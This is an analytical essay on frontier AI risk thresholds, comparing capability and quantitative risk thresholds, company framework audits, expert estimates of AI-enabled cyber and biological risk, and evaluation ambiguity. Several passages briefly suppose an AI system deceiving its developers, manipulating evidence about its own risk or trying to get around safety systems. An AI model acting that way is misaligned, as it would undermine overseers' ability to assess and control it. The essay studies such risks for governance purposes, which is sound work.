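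After the arithmetic in this example, the company would still need experts to judge which test results correspond to a rise of 0.001 percentage points in the success of real attacks, because no trial with human participants could detect a rise that small. The safeguard standard also needs care because it applies to whole attempts rather than single questions, which attackers can rephrase.

Filters also do nothing once somebody has stolen the model. Suppose the company's filters stop 99.5% of the added successes, and the remaining risk takes up half of the yearly limit. If a theft would restore the full added risk of 0.01, the chance of theft must be at most 1 in 200 a year to stay within the other half. The security staff's target then follows from the same tolerance as the filter team's. Campos and colleagues see this as a general advantage of safeguard thresholds, because a developer can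 work out how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it.

The company would also have to define what its limit covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each at 30 in a million. The regulators later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, about the same total. An AI company that allowed 1 in 10,000 for each of five kinds of catastrophe would be accepting up to 1 in 2,000 overall. It would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model or to all its models together.

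### A number that informs the decision

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. The main one is that a risk threshold directly concerns harm to people outside the company, which is what society cares about. A capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or miss one that matters.

The researchers also argue that a common unit would help companies allocate their safety effort consistently. For example, a company's biology threshold might allow a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, while its cybersecurity threshold allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of the same loss. The company could probably save more lives by moving some staff from cybersecurity to biology, but it can't see this if it defines both thresholds only by what a model can do. The researchers admit that risk estimates would reveal the mismatch even without a limit.

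The researchers also argue for a limit because, without one, a company can estimate a risk and then do nothing about it. A threshold links the estimate to a decision. This argument applies directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose risk analyses have no such limit.

A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the result was acceptable all along. The researchers acknowledge that a company has more reason to adjust the estimate if it can no longer adjust the limit.

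Finally, a risk threshold doesn't require particular safeguards. A regulator could set the limit and leave companies to find the cheapest way of meeting it, which would reward them for inventing better protections. This is a good answer to Anthropic's complaint that fixed lists of controls for advanced models were too rigid, since a limit on risk stays the same when the best controls change. However, the regulator would have to check each company's risk estimates case by case, and might need to produce its own.

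Although the GovAI researchers make this case, they don't go as far as SaferAI. They think risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions for now, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. They also consider three other objections: AI has too many uses for its makers to answer for every effect, companies could produce artificially low estimates, and the trade-offs involved are hard to agree on. They see these as reasons to design risk thresholds carefully rather than reject them.

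The researchers prefer to use risk thresholds indirectly. A company would choose a risk threshold, build risk models for a few important scenarios, and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. It would then set its capability threshold by considering that result along with expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having a backup for every important safeguard. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements. Day to day, staff would still work mainly from the capability threshold.

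A company could also compare its estimates directly with the risk threshold before a release. Exceeding the threshold could oblige the company to run more tests with outside evaluators, or to tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. The release wouldn't have to stop automatically. Many industries use two limits instead of a single cutoff. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a company must keep reducing risk that falls between the two until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

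The two positions differ on what the company should do in the invented example, where the unprotected model's risk was 100 times over the limit. SaferAI's rule would require the company to hold the model back until its safeguards stopped 99% of the added successes. Under the GovAI proposal, the company would have a strong reason to hold the model back, but it could go ahead if it had good grounds to distrust the estimate of 20 attempts a year. It could also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggested was too lax, if it distrusted the estimates or if the capability had substantial benefits.

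This flexibility weakens two of the five arguments. A threshold that only informs a decision gives less assurance that the company will act on its estimates. It also makes it easier for a company under pressure to justify the conclusion it wants, since it can usually find something wrong with an estimate it dislikes. A duty to notify the board or a regulator would preserve some of the benefit, because the company would have to defend its reasons to someone else. SaferAI's rule avoids the problem, but it makes a major decision depend on a number that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

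The GovAI researchers described their view as a recommendation for present conditions. They wrote that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role as estimates become more reliable, and they encouraged companies to start experimenting with such thresholds immediately. Both groups would prefer regulators to set the limits eventually. For now, both would have a developer start in much the same way, by choosing a number and using it when setting capability thresholds.

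### How the companies scored

SaferAI has also measured how far developers are from its proposal. Stelling and colleagues audited twelve companies against 65 criteria that they derived from the proposal. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 10% means the framework barely mentions the practice, and 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute them one by one.

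Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The auditors also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which suggests that most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

Every company scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance. Of that score, 80% depends on whether the company has defined a tolerance, and the rest on how it chose one. The definition part has three equally weighted components: a tolerance stated in words, a tolerance that includes a numeric probability, and a tolerance with numbers for both probability and severity.

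| Company | Whole framework | Tolerance stated in words | Setting a tolerance, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 3% |
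| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 3% |

One objection is that the auditors' marking scheme predetermined the result. Companies that prefer qualitative thresholds were bound to do badly on criteria that require numbers, and those criteria make up just over half of the tolerance mark. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words and had a perfect process for choosing it, but gave no numbers, would have scored only 47% on tolerance.

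The objection has some force, but the companies also did poorly on the part they could have answered without numbers, where nine of the twelve scored 25% or less. Even the higher scores were arguably generous. Meta earned its 75% by listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and xAI earned its 50% with its figures for deaths and damage, but neither company named a probability at which it would stop.

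A company can rate its risks in detail without saying which rating would be too high. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms on a scale from low to very high, and NVIDIA calculates a numeric score by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but both companies scored 3% on tolerance.

The companies did even worse on explaining how they chose a tolerance. None explained why its standard differed from those in other industries. Only Google DeepMind got credit for seeking outside guidance, scoring 10% for drawing on research and information from industry forums. The central step in SaferAI's proposal is showing that each pairing of capabilities and safeguards keeps the risk below the tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 50% on this step, and nine companies scored 10% or less.

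### What the scores can support

The audit measures agreement with SaferAI's proposal, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the proposal is right. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and write that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also disclose a stake in one of the results, since SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The auditors scored only what companies had published in their frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices and a vague document would score lower than one with impressive promises that it didn't keep. This partly explains why other graders have ranked the companies differently. The audit puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% on a broader set of safety practices.

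Some individual marks are open to dispute. The auditors gave no company more than 10% for numeric thresholds on its safeguards against misuse, and they write that none had specified a measurable one. But xAI's target of 1 in 20 for restricted questions looks like a measurable threshold, if a crude one. The audit also contains small inconsistencies. OpenAI leads on risk analysis with 28% in one table, while Meta leads with 30% in another. Neither problem changes the finding about tolerance.

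Auditors and developers also disagree more fundamentally about what the frameworks are for. The auditors gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" because outsiders can't hold a company to them. They acknowledge that flexible wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn as it goes. A developer could reasonably reply that the audit judged a working plan as if it were a binding commitment. That reply has become harder to defend since California and the European Union began to build these frameworks into their rules.

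One pattern in the results supports the developers. A company that copied the best existing practices would score 75% on governance but only about 28% on risk analysis. The auditors suggest that companies could borrow governance practices, such as internal audits and board risk committees, from banking or aviation, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This helps explain why no company has shown that its safeguards keep risk below a set level. It is a weaker excuse for not setting a risk tolerance, because a company can say how much risk is too much without estimating how much there is.

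### Newer ratings

The audit scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which a new version replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its own company ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index has more recent grades for frameworks, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its independent reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The four companies in the index that had published no framework each received a D- or an F.

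These grades are not directly comparable with the audit's percentages, because the reviewers chose their own weights and gave each company's framework a single letter, with no separate score for risk tolerance. The index is also not fully independent of SaferAI, which supplied the list of indicators and much of the evidence. But the reviewers did the grading themselves and reached a similar view of the thresholds, which the report describes as "rarely quantitative". It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

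The index also records how the companies had worded their tolerances by mid-2026. Anthropic, in a separate compliance document, covers "foreseeable and material" risks of large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths from a single incident. xAI's definition refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk. Meta, which revised its framework in April 2026, asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant but less severe harm, without defining either in detail.

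Some of this wording refers to likelihood as well as severity, but two careful people could still apply it to the invented model above and disagree about whether to release it. One might consider an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year trivial, while the other might think no added chance of a mass-casualty attack is trivial.

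## Can the risk from an AI model be estimated well enough?

Developers most often defend capability thresholds by arguing that nobody can estimate AI risk reliably. Some supporters of risk thresholds also doubt the estimates, including Koessler and colleagues, who called them "still highly unreliable" in 2024. Researchers have since published several numerical estimates of the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks and epidemics, so the argument can now be checked against actual estimates.

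### Where the uncertainty comes from

The developers' argument covers several problems, and some are easier to fix than others.

The most familiar difficulty is the lack of past incidents. No AI-enabled attack has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that developers want to prevent, so there is no record from which to calculate its frequency. Data are poor even for ordinary cybercrime, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found little information on how many groups carry out each type of attack and how often they try. Better reporting would help, but as more attackers use AI, it becomes harder to find out what they could do without it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests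 that trials with recruited participants may become the only way to measure how much AI helps attackers.

Rare, extreme events cause a different problem because they can dominate an average. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cause $1 million in damage each and one causes $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, and over 90% of it comes from a single attack. A researcher who studied 500 attacks would more likely than not miss the $10 billion one and put the average at $1 million. Experts find such extremes hard to judge intuitively. A limit on the yearly chance of an event killing over 1,000 people avoids part of the problem, since nobody has to estimate how bad the worst events would be.

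Jackson and colleagues think many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because risk models leave out unforeseen paths to harm. If so, a low estimate can't show that an AI model is safe. A high estimate may be enough to show that a model is unsafe, though it could overstate the risk from the known paths.

Attackers also change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for stealing and encrypting its victims' files, which now increasingly only steals them. Defenders adapt too. A researcher can build these reactions into a risk model, but each one adds more quantities to estimate. The alternative is to update simpler models often, which takes staff and money that the field doesn't have.

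Finally, different organizations hold the relevant information. A company can see how people use its model, while governments may know which groups are looking for weapons. Some of the missing data may therefore already exist, but the institutions that hold it would need to share it. Jackson and colleagues recommend sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted bodies. They cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which companies could report to when they hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

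### The invented attack with 2, 20 or 200 attempts

The example of the invented company in the previous section shows how much one unknown can matter. The company set its limit at an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and assumed 20 serious attempts a year. The table changes only the number of attempts.

| Serious attempts per year | Added attacks per year without safeguards | Added attacks per year if safeguards stop 99% | Share that safeguards must stop to meet the limit |
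|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 200 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

With 99% safeguards, the risk is a tenth of the limit in the first row and ten times the limit in the last, and none of this hundredfold difference comes from the AI model.

The range would widen further if the model's effect on each attempt could also be ten times smaller or larger than assumed. The most extreme combinations would then differ by a factor of 10,000. Suppose experts are 90% confident in each hundredfold range, and their errors follow a bell curve when measured in powers of ten. The combined 90% range is then about 670-fold if the two errors are unrelated (√(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 powers of ten), and the full 10,000-fold if they always move together. The range is narrower for unrelated errors because both are unlikely to be extreme in the same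 direction. The errors could well be linked, since more people might attempt attacks if an AI model made them more likely to succeed.

### A pilot with one step of a cyberattack

SaferAI, whose researchers want developers to set binding risk tolerances, has tried to connect benchmark scores to real-world risk. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues held a two-hour online workshop about one step of an attack on a large company. In the scenario, criminals have already fooled an employee with a targeted email and now have to create malware and install it on the company's systems.

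Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, in order of difficulty. The fastest human teams had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and then revised it.

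The experts thought the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the benchmark's hardest tasks, their estimates ranged from 40% to 65%.

These figures come from very few people. Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted, but some dropped out and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. That left five people's answers for the harder tasks. On the fourth task, the three in one group gave 60%, 55% and 60%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a capable model. The second thought that real malware work is much messier than a self-contained puzzle. Measured from the 25% baseline, the first group's estimates of the uplift were about four times the second's.

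More precise testing of the AI model would not have settled this, because both groups were looking at the same hypothetical test result. The researchers concluded that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter in the real world. They recommended tests that resemble the real task more closely, such as uplift trials, in which only some participants have a model's help.

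### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's December 2025 project covered whole attacks. Using the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray and colleagues modelled nine types, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They calculated the expected yearly damage for each type as:

*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

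The researchers first estimated these factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each expert gave a best guess and a range. A computer program repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

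Collecting the judgements took a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which involved up to 50 questions for each expert. For the other eight, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human specialist then looked for implausible values.

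In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected damage, and an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage appeared to fall with the AI of 2025. The researchers think this happened partly because the simulated experts had narrowed the ranges from the baseline, and removing the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average.

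The ransomware scenario for small businesses allowed a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. Their estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities, which have no fixed upper limit, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. This fits the invented example, in which the number of attempts had a large effect on the result.

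The researchers assumed that attackers could get past every safeguard and didn't model how defenders might respond, so none of these totals is an estimate of residual risk. To compare them with a risk threshold, a company would have to multiply them by the chance that an attacker gets the AI model's full help. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they thought the risk models could help defenders set priorities. The figures also predate Astra, the model that OpenAI placed at its highest threshold for cybersecurity in 2026.

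### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied biological risk by asking people about the final outcome instead of adding up the steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The researchers asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

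| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza capability, with AI safeguards and screening of genetic material orders | 0.4% |

These estimates have both parts of a risk threshold. The experts also expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the influenza scenario. But no single developer could provide all the safeguards. The experts assumed the most advanced models would be closed, so users couldn't download and modify them, and would resist attempts to get around their filters. They also assumed major economies would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to check customers and orders.

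Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did when the researchers tested it in April 2025. The 1.5% estimate could still be right, since it assumed a model had reached that level, but the experts' mistake about timing makes it harder to apply. Those who thought the result was years away may have imagined an AI that was also much better than o3 at everything else a weapon-maker needs.

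A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. The Institute's chart gives a 95% confidence interval for each median, which indicates how precisely the study estimated it. The interval doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, combines expert judgement with historical cases and reaches similar figures for a narrower threat. It estimates that if an AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Across the two studies, the AI capabilities they consider multiply the risk by roughly four to seven. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies rely partly on expert judgement,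 so they could share the same mistakes.

Checking such estimates against experience will take a long time. Even ten years without an epidemic of this kind would be only weak evidence for one estimate over another ten times higher. The chance of such a decade would be 86% if the true risk were 1.5% a year, and 98.5% if it were 0.15%.

### What risk modellers have not solved

SaferAI and several partner organisations brought 22 experts together to discuss these problems. In the resulting paper, published in September 2026, Jackson and colleagues describe validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but AI risk modellers have no such record of catastrophes, and their work aims to prevent the events that would provide one.

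Another unsolved problem is how the parts of a risk model depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If anyone who manages one step always manages the rest, it succeeds 50% of the time. AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most modellers still treat the steps as independent, partly because the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten. SaferAI's cyber models address part of the problem by using estimates of the chance of success at each step given success at the one before.

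Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because each added step needs another estimate. If the data are poor, the result may only look more precise. Workshop participants also disagreed about using AI in place of scarce human experts. It is quick and cheap, but an AI system that helps estimate the danger of similar systems may overlook the same problems they do, or eventually have reasons to mislead.

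The participants found partial remedies. Researchers can vary each input to see which ones change the estimate, as in the table of attempts above. They can check individual steps against uplift trials. They can also build several different models of the same threat, as climate scientists do, and see where the results agree. Two models might give very different totals but rank the same safeguard first, and a company could act on that ranking without knowing which total was right.

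### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of risk estimation often reply that other industries also started with poor numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, when commercial plants had had no catastrophic accidents from which to calculate a rate. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of disaster in a complex system. An event tree starts with a fault and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

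Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building fails 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives one radiation release per million years. But if whatever disables the cooling always breaches the containment too, the true rate is one per 100,000 years. Engineers therefore had to look for shared causes of failure, much as AI risk modellers now have to look for linked abilities.

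In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, and in January 1979 the Commission stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. The reviewers still valued the method and wanted regulators to use it more. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. Despite its unreliable total, the study's ranking of dangers had been useful, because it identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk when regulators paid more attention to large pipe breaks.

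This history supports starting to estimate risk before the estimates are good, but gives less support to making a number binding straight away. The Commission adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986, eleven years after the study, and used them to guide its rules rather than as a limit each plant had to meet. That is closer to GovAI's proposal, in which a risk threshold informs decisions, than to SaferAI's.

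The comparison between reactors and AI models has limits. A reactor consists of known parts, such as pumps and valves, that engineers can test separately, and its design may stay in use for decades. Nobody can break a language model into parts with known failure rates, and developers replace their models within months. Unlike a pump, a model may also try to get around a safety system. When the Commission set its 1986 goals, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk. The goals therefore include no number for deliberate attack, the main concern in AI misuse, even though nuclear power is the industry that supporters of risk thresholds cite most often.

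Insurance offers a partial precedent for estimating the risk of deliberate harm. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues for a similar exercise for severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of how much damage an attack would do, but the number of people likely to attempt one would remain uncertain.

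### Risk Reports and safety cases

Developers have begun to publish or require risk assessments that cover more than capabilities, but these don't have to include a probability. Anthropic's policy says that its Risk Reports will explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, "providing an assessment of the overall level of risk". A report could do this with a number or with a phrase such as "very low". Anthropic promised to quantify risk when it announced the reports, but the policy itself sets its standards in words. For basic chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Two reviewers who accept the same estimate could still disagree about whether the increase is significant.

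OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply to an earlier stage, the reinforcement learning runs in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation, and ideally a full safety case, before any frontier run continues. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's detailed summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team writes a dissenting report with a separate risk assessment, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time. The summary includes no acceptable probability of harm.

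These procedures could catch errors that a numerical estimate would miss, such as a flaw in the software meant to contain the model. But they don't settle how safe a system needs to be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that has to show a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Somebody has to decide what "acceptably" means before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as one source of evidence for a safety case, so the two methods could be used together.

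For loss of control, a good qualitative argument may be the most that anyone can offer for now. There are no past cases to count, and the system under study might manipulate the evidence. A precise probability calculated from manipulated evidence would be worse than no number. Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence if AI systems eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment while being capable of deceiving their developers.

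### How accurate an estimate has to be

Whether an estimate is good enough depends on the decision it informs. In the invented example, the number of attempts could be anywhere from 2 to 200 a year. If the safeguards stop less than 90% of the added successes, the company exceeds its limit even with 2 attempts. If they stop more than 99.9%, it stays within the limit even with 200. The hundredfold uncertainty therefore affects the decision only if the safeguards stop between 90% and 99.9% of the added successes.

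A company in that middle range could assume the worst case and build 99.9% safeguards. If there were only 20 attempts, its safeguards would be ten times better than necessary. Learning the real number could save it that effort, which is a practical reason for governments to share what they know. The company would also have to show that its safeguards were that good. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks get through, it would need to run about 3,000 realistic test attacks with no successes. Even then, real attackers might try something the testers hadn't.

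Choosing between two safeguards against the same threat is much easier, because the unknown number of attempts cancels out. Safeguards that stop 99% of added successes leave a fifth as much added risk as safeguards that stop 95%, whether there are 2 attempts a year or 200. A company still needs to estimate the number of attempts when it compares biological attacks with cyberattacks, or compares either with a fixed limit. Jackson and colleagues similarly think rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

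The two-limit approach that many industries use can also allow for uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK's nuclear regulator, which considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, a hundred times lower. An AI company with a similar pair of limits would withhold a model if the whole range of its risk estimate lay above the upper limit, and could release it if the whole range lay below the lower one. The ranges of many current estimates would probably include at least one of the limits. The company would then need more evidence or better safeguards, but it would know which uncertainty to reduce.

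### Evidence that would settle the question

Two tests could show whether risk estimates are improving. Forecasters could predict the result of an uplift trial before it begins, which would check their judgement on one step of a risk model. Separate teams could also model the same attack without seeing each other's figures. There would be a much stronger case for using their risk estimates in decisions if these regularly fell within a factor of ten of each other, but if they differed by a factor of 1,000, the developers' objection would look right, at least for that type of attack.

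Cybercrime offers the best chance of testing a complete risk model because attacks are frequent. Researchers could publish forecasts of next year's ransomware damage and compare them with the actual damage, though the comparison would be rough because sources disagree widely about losses. They could also measure what share of serious incidents followed a path that no risk model had included. A high share would suggest that the models' total risk estimates leave out much of the danger, even if experts had estimated the rest carefully.

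Estimating the risk from ransomware accurately would show that the method works where people can check the results, which nobody has yet established. It would not prove that anyone can estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic. For epidemics, the most useful new evidence would probably be laboratory trials of what novices can do with a model's help, and government information on how many people are trying to cause one.

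## Do capability thresholds give clear test results?

The difficulty of estimating risk favours capability thresholds only if tests can show when a model has crossed one. Tests can easily measure some of what a model knows. A developer can find out in an afternoon how many virology questions its model answers correctly, while nobody can look up how many people are planning to release a pathogen. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help, and no set of questions measures that directly.

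### Turning a sentence into a test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its basic threshold for chemical and biological weapons at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. To test a model against that phrase, staff have to imagine a specific attack, find tasks that can stand in for it, decide what result counts as a pass, and leave a margin for progress after the test.

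Testers might picture a biology graduate working alone on a known virus in a rented laboratory. A group of five with a trained chemist might need quite different help, so a model could be dangerous in one scenario and nearly useless in the other. Anthropic narrows the scenario for its more advanced threshold, which covers novel weapons. The attackers are a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The model has to replace a kind of specialist that is rare worldwide, with numbers in the hundreds, for example. Testers still have to decide which weapon to consider and how far such a team would get without the model.

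Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about failed experiments, written plans that experts grade, or laboratory work with a harmless organism. Each substitute leaves something out. A written exam doesn't test manual skill, and growing a harmless organism doesn't test whether someone could get restricted material without alerting the police.

Setting the pass mark is harder still. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task using the internet, and 20% complete it with the model's help. The model has doubled the success rate, but four in five novices still fail, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the help is significant. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will usually fail if testers give it a single try, but an attacker can keep trying, and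 ten independent tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

Finally, a model may improve after the test, through better tools or further training. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this with a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold, and set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 the company replaced both figures with more general requirements that testers match the effort likely attackers would make and estimate informally how further training would change the results. Anthropic also let six months of improvements accumulate between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

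These changes were sensible responses to experience. They also moved more of the decision from the written rule to the people applying it.

### Biology tests that settled neither question

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it. It said the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give a definite answer.

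Its main example was biology. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily. While models failed these tests, the company had a strong argument that the risk was low, since a model that can't explain how to grow a virus is unlikely to teach a novice to do it. Once models passed, the company could no longer make that argument, but it didn't have a strong case for high risk either, because a novice with good instructions may still fail at the lab work.

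To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. It wrote that the results "remain ambiguous". Its announcement didn't include the trial's design, number of participants or success rates, so readers can't tell whether the model made little difference or the trial was too small to detect a difference.

A trial that finds no clear effect doesn't show that a model gives no help, because the trial may be too small to detect it. Suppose 50 novices work with a model and 50 without, and five succeed with the model compared with three without it. The model seems to have raised the success rate from 6% to 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points worse to 15 points better. A trial would need roughly 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise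 from 6% to 10%.

Anthropic also attributed the ambiguity to how long such studies take, since more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial finds that last year's model gave novices a lot of help, this year's stronger model probably does too, but a finding of no effect might not hold for the newer model.

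The ambiguity also undermined one of the policy's original aims. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. An uncertain result was enough for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but the company said such a result made "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same.

### Acting without an answer

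Developers can reasonably reply that an unclear test can still lead to a clear decision. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards only if staff showed that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply stricter safeguards. If staff couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, they also couldn't show that it was far below, so the stricter safeguards applied.

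The company handled biology this way when it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025, and it has described its general approach to ambiguous cases as precautionary. A false alarm would require some engineering work and inconvenience legitimate researchers whose requests the filters blocked.

OpenAI followed the same logic with Astra, but the doubt lasted only 25 days before the company confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. One likely reason is that software is easier to test than biology. A model can attempt the whole job on a computer, and the resulting attack either works or doesn't. Testing a biology threshold takes people, laboratories and months of waiting. How clear a threshold's test results are therefore depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

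Google DeepMind defines each Critical Capability Level as a minimal set of abilities, so its testers can in principle show that a model is below the level by finding one necessary ability that it lacks. Confirming that a model has reached the level is harder, because they would have to show that it has every ability in the set. They also have to be right about which abilities are necessary.

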